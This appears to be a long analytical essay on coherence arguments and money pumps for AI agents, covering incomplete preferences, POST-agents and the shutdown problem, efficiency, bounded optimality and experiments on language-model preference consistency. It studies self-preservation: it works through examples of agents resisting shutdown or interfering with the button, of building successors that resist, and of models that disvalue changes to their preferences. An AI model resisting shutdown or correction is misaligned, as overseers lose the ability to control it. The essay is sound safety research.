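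The extent of this freedom depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the director will receive another letter next year, with the same two possible offers. If they accept only the first kind of offer this year and only the second kind next year, they can expect to gain half a reader and half a person reaching sixty in total. If they accept whatever arrives in both years, they can expect to gain one of each. Accepting only one kind of offer is acceptable in each year by itself, but the two plans together are wasteful, like the one-product schedules at the two work sites. A director who plans both years together will therefore use rates that are consistent across the two years, though their preferences don't determine which rates.

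I think this explains much of the disagreement. Petersen is right that several plans remain acceptable at the start, however large the tree is, but Wentworth and Lorell are also right that the more choices an agent plans together, the more its behaviour within the chosen plan looks like maximising one utility function.

Contracts may also be unavailable or too expensive. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation can't always make trades that would benefit both. Parts of a single computer program might be able to avoid this problem by inspecting each other, but only if the program's design allows it.

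### When an adversary chooses the menu

Thornley's rule protects an agent that can turn down bad offers, but an adversary may choose the agent's options and leave out declining. One critic gives the example of a sheep, which can't avoid being eaten by a clever wolf simply by turning down an offer.

Complete preferences wouldn't protect the sheep either. If every available option is bad, a utility maximiser picks the least bad one and still loses. As with the passenger who has to take the next taxi, the loss is no evidence about whether the agent's preferences are coherent.

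An adversary can also hide later offers. Suppose the director swaps A for B, and the adversary then cancels B and leaves a choice between teaching nine people to read and teaching ten. Both are worse than A, so Thornley's rule forbids both. The director should obviously choose ten, but can no longer avoid a loss. The director got into this position by not knowing what was coming, and a utility maximiser with the same false beliefs could make the same mistake.

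Preferential gaps do create one extra weakness, because the director has to remember the offers it has refused. A utility maximiser that cares only about final outcomes can forget them, since it needs to know only what it has now and what it may be offered later. An adversary could make thousands of offers, wait until the director has forgotten A, and then propose the swap from B to A-minus. The director can defend against this by keeping records, which take memory and time, or by adopting an exact exchange rate.

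### Agents that don't mind being shut down

Preferential gaps matter for AI safety because an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about whether people shut it down. Suppose an agent prefers earning $11 for its user to earning $10, and is indifferent between earning $10 and being shut down. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must prefer earning $11 to being shut down, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is instead indifferent between earning $11 and being shut down, it must prefer shutdown to earning $10, which gives it a reason to cause shutdown. Only an agent with a preferential gap can lack a preference both between shutdown and earning $10 and between shutdown and earning $11.

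Thornley argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, failed to design a shutdownable agent in 2015 because they considered only complete preferences. They believed that coherence arguments required preferences to be complete.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a related theorem from Thornley (2024). The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press.

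The theorem assumes that preferences don't depend on the menu, so an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y on one menu does so on every menu that contains both. Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only if it isn't the last one, violates this condition. The theorem also assumes that the agent uses backward induction and cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of the consequences.

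Thorstad accepts these assumptions for an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, but doubts that they hold after such a request. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an AI system evidence that continuing could be harmful. A system that respects people's wishes will also distinguish outcomes in which it obeyed a request from those in which it didn't.

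Thornley doesn't want to rely on this, because whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences, which developers might fail to instil. For example, manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding shutdown by doing a good job doesn't.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, last revised July 2026) proposes giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it is shut down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Unlike the gaps in the charity director's preferences, these gaps remain however much one of the trajectories is improved.

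Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't pay to change the probabilities of outcomes between which it has no preference. For example, someone who has no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Together with some further conditions, this assumption implies that a POST-agent won't pay to make a longer or shorter life more likely.

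Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life in which it makes 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer life in which it makes 3. If it resists, it makes one paperclip fewer in each case, but the longer life now has a 90% chance. The expected numbers are

allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

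An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a longer one, so the POST-agent allows it.

Other researchers propose giving up a different axiom, continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that if the utility of the task and the utility of shutdown simply add up, a robot can be both useful and shutdownable only if its preference about shutdown depends on the person's instruction. The paper's solution uses lexicographic utilities, which violate continuity because no gain in a lower-ranked consideration can compensate for a loss in a higher-ranked one.

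### Plans that interfere with the button

The dispute about contracts also affects Thornley's proposal. Suppose a POST-agent will learn tomorrow whether a short or a long life earns more coins. Both are equally likely, and the better length earns 10 coins while the other earns 1. There is a 50% chance that the operators will press the button and make the agent's life short. After learning which length is better, the agent can pay one coin to choose a length and raise its probability to 90%.

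If the agent waits for the news before deciding, it will leave the button alone. When long lives pay better, for example, interfering would give it 9 coins in a long life and 0 in a short one, instead of 10 and 1.

But suppose the agent compares whole plans today. If it plans never to interfere, it expects 5.5 coins in a life of either length. If it plans always to make the better-paying length more likely, each length still has a 50% chance overall, and in a life of either length it expects

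0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1 coins.

A POST-agent that chooses whole plans and holds to them will interfere with the button, because the plan to interfere is better for both lengths. Resolute choice here leads to the behaviour the gaps were meant to prevent, though it was supposed to let an agent keep its gaps without wasting anything.

This example works because the length of the agent's life is evidence about the payoff at that length. Thornley discusses other cases in which length is evidence of what the agent can achieve, and expects them to cause few problems in practice. A POST-agent may resist shutdown in such cases, but Thornley argues that it will do so openly and with few resources, which gives the operators a chance to notice. The proposal doesn't rule out all resistance. How much resistance remains depends partly on whether the agent decides move by move or commits to plans in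 advance.

A POST-agent might also create new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for it to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would be POST-agents too. To build a different kind of agent, the original agent would probably have to run a training process, which people could detect more easily.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of time before shutdown. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each.

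Choosing at random whether to delay shutdown would be undesirable in a deployed system. Thornley argues that a capable agent in the real world won't do this, because it can never be certain how long it will run. On his account, every length keeps some probability whatever the agent does, so resisting shutdown only shifts probability between lengths, and a POST-agent won't give anything up to do that. The experiments show that developers can train these preferences in a simple setting, but they don't test whether an agent with these preferences would refrain from resisting shutdown when it is uncertain how long it will run.

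Cullen and colleagues score an agent's usefulness separately for each length of life. If Pr(l) is the probability of length l, C(l) the number of coins the agent expects to collect in a life of that length, and M(l) the highest number it could expect, then

usefulness = the sum over all lengths of Pr(l) × C(l)/M(l).

Suppose a short life offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin has a usefulness of

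1/2 × 1/1 + 1/2 × 100/100 = 1,

which is the highest possible score. But it collects only 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 100. Thorstad objects that this loss can be arbitrarily large, because we can keep adding coins to the long life. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The neutral agent is efficient relative to the strategies that lead to a life of the same length, and it loses nothing by its own preferences when it sometimes chooses a short life. The user, who wants coins, gets about half as many as from an agent that always delayed shutdown to collect more. But Thornley wants to prevent agents from doing that, so some of this loss is unavoidable.

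## Which inefficiencies optimisation would remove

A POST-agent gives up coins by design, but most waste in an AI system is accidental. Writers on AI use "optimisation" for several processes that could remove this waste. Developers train a system until it does well, companies drop systems that do worse than their rivals', and a capable system may notice and correct its own mistakes. Each process covers only some options, and the waste that remains depends on which options it misses.

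### Waste that people could predict

Yudkowsky set out a careful version of the argument in 2015, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. It starts from the point that incoherent behaviour is wasteful, and adds that strong, general optimisation will remove a behaviour if a clearly visible alternative dominates it. The system doesn't need to know any decision theory. If a system with goals keeps losing $150 on taxis, it would rather keep the money. A training process would also reward keeping it, and natural selection would favour systems that kept it.

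The argument also assumes that any AI system powerful enough to matter has been heavily optimised. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue that the practical ways of building a powerful system involve strong optimisation, and that such a system would probably then optimise itself. Developers could avoid both only by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms and then somehow preventing the system from changing itself or building other agents.

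Even such a system wouldn't be perfectly coherent, as Yudkowsky concedes. Suppose someone asks an AI system how likely a mathematical statement A is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and another statement B are both true. B is a useful step towards proving A, so considering B makes A look more plausible, and the system answers 50%. But A and B can't be more likely to both be true than A is to be true. The system never assigned both probabilities at once, but an observer would see an inconsistency that no new evidence explains.

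One defence of the argument is that advanced systems will strictly obey some theory of rationality for reasoners with limited computation. Yudkowsky finds this plausible, but nobody knows exactly what the theory would be. He therefore relies on the claim that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large violation in advance. If a violation is simple enough for us to predict and large enough for us to care about, the system should be able to find it with little computation, and it should be damaging enough for the system to fix. In the example with A and B, we could predict the violation only if we already knew that B helps to prove A, and a system more capable than us could have thought of B too.

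By this standard, a strongly optimised agent shouldn't keep the wasteful work schedule for the two sites, because anyone who looks at the table can find the better one. Nor should it keep the wasteful schedule for the circle of twenty sites. Only one of more than a million alternatives is better, but the pattern is so regular that a person can see it at once.

If the agent has 300 sites, and each must either keep its product or switch completely, there are more than 10⁹⁰ combinations. If only one of these would double the output, and it follows no pattern, no person could name it and the agent may never find it either. The agent can then go on producing half of what it could and still appear coherent to us.

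Yudkowsky grants several loopholes, one of which is that the system may have inconsistencies that do it no harm. For example, it might name its temporary files "red" rather than "blue", "blue" rather than "green", and "green" rather than "red". We could predict this circular preference, but if the names make no difference and the system would never give up anything to change one, it has no reason to use even a little computation to remove it.

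A particular kind of training could also produce a very capable system while reliably failing to remove some form of incoherence. The incoherence would last only if the system tolerated it too, rather than fixing what its developers missed. The argument may not apply to some unusual designs, and there may be an undiscovered alternative that is better than probability theory and decision theory.

The last loophole is the step from "we can't predict a specific violation" to "we should reason about the system as if it were coherent". Yudkowsky knew of no relevant case where this step would fail, but the 300 sites seem to provide one. If a mathematician proved that a combination with double the output existed, without finding it, we still couldn't name the agent's mistake. But if we treated the agent as coherent over all possible schedules, we would expect twice the output it actually produces.

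Yudkowsky recommends against imagining that advanced AI will make blunders we can specify in advance. He also warns developers against safety plans that would fail catastrophically if a system turned out not to follow decision theory.

### Efficient compared with whom

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines efficiency through this comparison with human observers. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict.

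For beliefs, this means you can't tell which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligent system may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could tell that it would overestimate the number by 10%, it could find and correct the same error.

For actions, it means that the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Arbital calls this instrumental efficiency. If H is the set of strategies that you can think of within the domain, and s is the agent's strategy, then

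EU(s) ≥ EU(h) for every h in H.

This is stricter than being undominated. Making 30 gadgets and no widgets at the two sites is undominated, but an agent that sells kits would have none to sell, and anyone could suggest a better plan.

If we know that an agent is instrumentally efficient, we can rule out some predictions about it even when we can't predict what it will do. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system devoted to making paperclips will follow a plan that yields 1,000 of them, and we can think of a plan that yields 1,200. If the system is efficient relative to us, it won't use the first plan, unless one of the two estimates is wrong. It may not use our plan either, because it may have a better one.

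An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he didn't extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might still have found a better move.

Efficiency depends on the domain as much as on the observer. The chess program is efficient among legal moves. But a child in a losing position could think of distracting the opponent or asking to finish the game tomorrow, and the program can't consider either. Whether the program is efficient relative to the child depends on whether those count as options.

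Corporations aren't efficient relative to people, even in their own line of business. If they were, we could get the best nuclear power station any human could imagine by offering one of them a well-drafted contract. A company's share price often rises as soon as the company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. Investors can make money by trading until a wrong share price is right, but they usually have no way to profit from correcting a bad policy, so the policy can last for years. Traders optimise prices very strongly, but they don't optimise most of the decisions inside the company.

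Instrumental efficiency also requires an agent to search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans can. Even a perfect search finds only the best strategy the agent can conceive of, so if a person can think of a better one, the agent isn't efficient relative to that person. In some situations, the agent may be able to conceive of another strategy that is just as good, but to be efficient in every situation, it must also do well when the person's strategy is the only good one.

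For example, no amount of optimisation over one-site changes would lead the two-site agent to the better schedule. So training a system harder on the options it already considers doesn't make it efficient relative to people who consider more options.

A critic commenting on the Arbital entry objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on a property as strong as efficiency, since a system could be economically valuable or dangerous while people still understood some things better than it did. A defender of the entry replied that enough cognitive power would plausibly produce efficiency, and that the concept helps in answering anyone who predicts that a very capable system will miss an obviously better strategy. The defender conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion.

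### Self-reform, design and competition

A theorem about coherence can't change how an agent behaves, but an agent or its developers may respond to the losses the theorem describes. Katja Grace, who wrote the reply to Shah for AI Impacts, suggests three ways these losses could lead to more coherent agents. An agent may reform its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce agents may make them more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

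Grace illustrates self-reform with an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The $5 membership would have been cheaper and less restrictive.

Shah pointed out that some utility function fits any such series of choices. For example, the assistant might like agreeing to offers. Grace replies that what matters is the mechanism inside the assistant. If the assistant has something like a preference for saving its user's money, and gives that preference a different weight in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could explain its behaviour differently.

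She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting, while the other is stuck disagreeing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the couple who disagree to drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones might buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls each time. It will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve, and is much less likely to start valuing an elaborate sequence of purchases for its own sake. Settling on one rate would make it better at collecting balls, so Grace thinks that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and so at least weakly towards risk.

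She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. This may tell us little about AI, because computers have learned to do some things far faster than humans did. Evolution may even have favoured some inconsistency, since hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

In a note, Grace adds that it isn't clear whether an incoherent agent should want to reform. For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It sells an apple for $1 and buys it back for $2. It now has a dollar less, but it considers both trades fair, so by those comparisons its new position is exactly as good as the one it started with.

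The agent also prefers more money to less, which supports the opposite conclusion. We can show it that its comparisons conflict, but not which of them it should give up. It could become consistent by choosing a single price for apples or by no longer caring about money. Grace guesses that such agents often do want to reform in practice, and that how they do it depends on their design.

Developers avoid this problem because they can judge the agent by their own preferences. They may want to change even a perfectly coherent agent. Suppose an assistant consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, and pays $15 for one when its owner would have refused to pay $13. The assistant has wasted nothing by its own standards, but its owner has a good reason to retrain it.

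Training can correct only the waste that occurs during training. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training can remove the loss of one apple by adjusting any of the three exchange rates. Yudkowsky compares the result to a long piece of arithmetic, where the conclusion is true if every step follows the rules, even though nobody can check each step against all numbers. Similarly, small parts of a system that are consistent with each other can add up to an imperfect version of a utility function.

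How thoroughly optimisation removes inefficiencies depends on which trades the system encounters in training. If training never includes a chance to swap oranges for apples, it won't push the system to adjust the other two exchange rates, and the system may start losing apples only after deployment.

Some training methods reward consistency directly, but in a different sense. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that improve a language model's accuracy without outside supervision, such as having models debate. It shows that these methods all search for the most compressible and jointly predictable behaviour across contexts. A model's answers can be consistent in this sense while an agent built on that model still wastes money on trades.

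Competition can expose circular preferences that training misses, because rivals can look for them. Suppose a taxi passenger loses money only if three particular offers arrive in the right order, and each has a 1% chance of being the next to arrive. At random, they will do so about once in a million sets of three offers. A rival who knows the passenger's preferences can make the three offers in that order every time. *Agency and Coherence* observes that most AI models train without rivals trying to exploit them, so they face weaker pressure to become coherent, although enough training might make up for this.

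Competition can also reward speed over consistency. A comment on the post compares an agent that is always coherent and takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of steps. In a race of 68 steps, the faster agent avoids any incoherent move with probability

0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50.5%,

so it wins slightly more than half the time. With 69 steps, the probability falls just below half. The result depends on what the competition rewards. If one incoherent move ruins a task, the faster agent completes only about half as many 68-step tasks in a day as the coherent one, so it would win most of the races but lose a contest over total output.

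### Bales on exploitation

*Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines a simple version of the argument with three premises: that money pumps justify all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that advanced AI will not be open to money pumps, and that knowing it acts as if it maximised expected utility would help us predict what it does. Bales argues that each premise is false or unsupported, and considers what could replace it.

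The premise about the axioms fails at continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. In the closest case, an agent pays a cent to remove a risk of disaster, however small the risk, and Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid even this. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. The system wouldn't therefore be easy to cheat. If a stranger asked for £100 to prevent infinite suffering, it would still have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

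We could instead drop continuity and use a weaker model of the agent, though we may not learn much from it. Or we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and remember that we have assumed it. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and thinks the money pump for it probably does succeed for modelling how AI systems behave.

Bales questions the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, pointing out that successful institutions often don't. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose one member ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face strong competition, yet they keep this procedure, presumably because cyclic preferences rarely hurt them or because voting has other benefits. Greater intelligence may not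 make an agent more coherent either, since many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of immunity to money pumps. Immunity usually helps only if a rival knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to do so. If the agent's circular preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the rival needs access to the mineral. Immunity also protects against only one kind of exploitation. Threats, fraud and better knowledge of the stock market work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

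Making an AI system's preferences consistent has larger downsides than it may seem. Developers could instead teach the system about finance, which might save it more money for the same effort. A system that builds its own successor may also lose by making the successor coherent. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it gives the successor a consistent ranking with A above C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, although the original system prefers C. If the original cares about outcomes regardless of which system causes them, it will think the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

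Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects optimisation to push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, most strongly in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. Since current systems learn in a training environment, he suggests they may come closest to maximising expected utility in similar environments.

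This is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky claims. He expects optimisation to remove violations that are predictable, harmful and easy to fix, and Bales argues that it won't remove all the others. The company board is a harder case, because anyone who has studied voting can predict that such circles will sometimes arise. Yudkowsky could answer that the circles do little harm, or that corporations aren't optimised strongly enough for the argument to apply to them. Both answers are reasonable, but they show how much the argument depends on what counts as "strong and general" optimisation. If decades of commercial competition aren't enough, we need an independent way to tell how much would be.

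Bales objects to the remaining premise because, as Shah argued, any behaviour fits some utility function, so we have to know something about what AI systems value to make useful predictions. We might learn this by studying current training methods, or we might have general reasons to expect simple utility functions. But once we know a system's goals, we may learn more about its behaviour from them than from expected utility theory. Bales recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and informal ideas about goals, and trusting none of them very much.

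Developers also have some choice about how far coherence extends. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a rational agent doesn't need to maximise expected utility, and that we can build AI tools with locally coherent preferences that no single utility function represents. For example, an assistant could make consistent choices when booking travel and when editing text without any exchange rate between cheaper flights and better prose. Keeping these preferences separate is easier if nobody asks the assistant to trade one against the other.

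### Choosing between programs

So far, an agent's options have been acts, trades and plans, as if thinking about them took no time or computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian treat the options as programs instead. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would achieve higher expected utility in the same environment. They argue that bounded optimality is desirable in real systems and show how to construct programs that provably have it.

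In symbols, let L be the set of programs that the machine can run, and V(l) the expected utility of running program l on that machine in the given environment. A bounded-optimal program l* satisfies

V(l*) ≥ V(l) for every l in L.

V(l) already accounts for the time a program spends thinking, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A bounded-optimal program may therefore choose a worse act than one that was available, if finding the better act would have taken too long.

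For example, suppose a trading program can make 1,000 decisions a day, each worth $1 on average. It has a few circular preferences. It could check every decision for consistency, but this would take 1% of its time, leaving time for only 990 decisions. The table shows what it earns in a day if the circular preferences cost it $3, and if a rival finds them and takes $50.

| Program | Circles cost $3 a day | A rival takes $50 a day |
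|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | $997 | $950 |
| Checks every trade | $990 | $990 |

Without the rival, the better program leaves the circles alone. On this machine, checking for them would be worthwhile only if they cost more than $10 a day. If the machine were ten times as fast and there were still only 1,000 decisions to make, the program could check every trade in its spare time, and removing the same inconsistency would be worthwhile.

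This example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about predictable violations. If a person can point to one particular circle, the program can refuse one of the trades in it, which may take almost no computation even when searching for every circle would take too much. So we should expect a well-designed program to lack the circles we can name, but to keep others that would take a lot of computation to find.

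Bounded optimality is often too strict to be practical, because a small change to the machine can change which program is best. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* therefore also defines a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is a constant k such that, on all sufficiently hard problems, the program would do at least as well on a machine k times faster as the best program does on the original machine.

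An agent can also save computation by ignoring detail. Bales notes that maximising expected utility exactly is intractable if an agent describes the world too finely, but becomes manageable with a coarser description. Forty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a trillion possible states of the world, and ten into only 1,024. An agent that considers only ten of the forty facts can feasibly be coherent over the options it distinguishes, but it will miss any opportunity that depends on the other thirty.

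### Relative and absolute coherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by acting inconsistently. In early 2026, RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their technical measure of incoherence had little to do with what people normally mean by the word.

A commenter on the post thought both sides might be conflating two ideas, and suggested calling them relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent uses its parts compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. Absolute coherence is the agent's ability to put many things together. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can now do far more.

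We can express relative coherence as the ratio of what an agent achieves to the most it could achieve after a small rearrangement. An agent that completes 20 kits a day, and can't improve on this by any small change to its schedule, has a relative coherence of 20/20, or 100%. It then learns to operate a new machine, runs it alongside its other work, and completes 30 kits a day. If it rearranged the other work around the machine, it could complete 60. The agent's output has risen by half, but its relative coherence has fallen to 30/60, or 50%.

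A new ability can have this effect because it can be combined with everything the agent could already do, and the agent may take a long time to find the good combinations. An infant with five possible actions has ten pairs to coordinate, while someone with fifty skills has 1,225. The commenter describes someone who learns the theorems in a mathematics textbook well enough to solve its exercises, but doesn't see how they relate to other theorems or where else they apply. This person is better at mathematics than before, but does a smaller share of what their knowledge would allow.

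The ratio depends on which rearrangements count as small. In the circle of twenty sites, only a change at all twenty sites improves the schedule, so the agent's relative coherence is 100% if "small" means a change at up to nineteen sites, and 50% if we let it change all twenty. A claim that a system became more or less coherent as it gained abilities is therefore incomplete until we specify how much rearrangement we allow.

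Another commenter replied that the textbook example isn't the worst kind of incoherence. The new theorems don't yet help the reader's other knowledge, but they don't damage it, whereas someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is working against themselves. This difference affects what optimisation is likely to remove. People can see the effort they wasted on abandoned commitments without imagining a better life, but to notice that a theorem would solve a problem in another field, they have to think of combining the two.

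Long tasks also put pressure on an agent not to undo its own work. Another participant in the discussion of RobertM's post argued that solving a new problem through a long chain of reasoning requires coherence throughout the chain, and that AI companies are deliberately training for this. A programming agent that spends a day on one repair will fail if it keeps reversing its earlier changes. But it can succeed at that repair and still make conflicting choices in its next project. Training on long tasks therefore gives us more reason to expect coherence within a task than across tasks.

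The commenter who proposed the two terms warned that low relative coherence shouldn't reassure anyone, because a less coherent agent can defeat a more coherent one if it is sufficiently more intelligent. A nematode worm may be more coherent in this sense than a human, and a human more coherent than the first AI system substantially smarter than people. But a young civilisation of orcas would be safer with the worm as a neighbour than with humans, and safer with humans than with the AI system.

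Such an agent also has to decide how much effort to spend on becoming more coherent. Suppose it could stop work for a month to reorganise itself, and would then produce 20% more every month. If it has T months in total, reorganising pays when

1.2 × (T − 1) > T,

which is true when T is greater than 6. An agent with a three-month project should put up with the waste. An agent with an open-ended goal and many years to pursue it should take the month off and reorganise first.

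## How current AI systems choose from short menus and in open-ended work

Researchers can check how much waste remains in AI systems by watching what they choose. Some experiments ask a language model to pick between two sentences. Others let it shop among hundreds of businesses or run a small store for months. Language models have looked far more coherent when picking between two sentences. Many of the models described here date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores don't show what the newest models can do.

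### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes were short texts such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers concentrated on the pairs likely to be most informative.

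They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. They then looked for a utility function that predicts these probabilities. The function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for some inconsistency, and predicts

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average for x is one point higher than for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

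These functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from an agent that chose at random.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. For a lottery such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the researchers compared the utility implied by the model's choices about the lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models. In another test, models judged situations that differed in how likely they were to lead to the better of two endings, for example 70% for one situation and 20% for another. Larger models tended to value the situations for the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

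Averaging over both orders can hide how much a model's answer depends on the order. Suppose a model always picks a parrot over a goldfish when the parrot comes first, but only 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, which looks like a moderate preference for parrots. But someone who asks once, with the goldfish first, has a 60% chance of getting the goldfish as the answer. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make bookings, therefore requires evidence that order doesn't drive an agent's choices before identifying the agent's preferences.

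The forced answer also makes preferential gaps hard to see, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treat more confident choices as a sign that preferences are becoming complete.

Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. By comparing choices about different numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. The researchers add that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. The models were choosing between descriptions of the future and had no option to resist.

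### The same preferences in dollars

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a description of what a person likes. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In others, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

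Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X, which costs $200, and up to $420 for flight Y, which costs $260. Buying X would leave the person $100 better off, and buying Y $160. So when the model compares the two offers directly, it should answer that the price of Y could rise by $60 before the offers were equally good. If it answers $20 instead, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

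An assistant that relied on both kinds of answer could lose money. Y is worth $120 more than X by its separate valuations, but only $80 more by its direct comparison. It might pay $110 to switch from X to Y, then accept $90 to switch back, leaving its user $20 poorer with the same flight. An assistant that relied on only one kind of answer would avoid this particular loss.

Ford and colleagues also compared the answer to a direct question about two offers with the sum of the answers along a chain of intermediate offers. The two should agree. They averaged repeated answers so that random variation couldn't explain a persistent disagreement, and still found large inconsistencies across the six models, particularly between the two kinds of question. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers.

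This test is harder than ranking outcomes, and it assumes more. The method treats a dollar as worth the same whatever else the person has bought, which may be false for someone short of money. It also checks only whether the answers agree with one another, so a model could pass and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### Decoys and budgets

Another way to test choices from short menus is to add an option that should make no difference. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) sets out such a test for a commercial system that chooses from a list of labels, for example to identify the topic of a bank customer's message. Researchers first record how the system divides its support between labels A and B. Then they add a label from an unrelated field, a random label from the same field, a label that resembles A or B, or a paraphrase of B. They also add many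 more labels to the menus while keeping all the earlier ones.

Two theories of choice predict different results when a paraphrase of an option is added to the menu. Suppose a system gives A and B half its support each, and the menu then gains a paraphrase of B. If the balance between A and B must stay the same whatever else is on the menu, each of the three options gets a third. If the system instead treats the two versions of B as one option, A keeps its half and each version of B gets a quarter. The second result violates the axiom that irrelevant alternatives don't affect the balance between existing options, but it seems more sensible, so a violation can be harmless or even an improvement.

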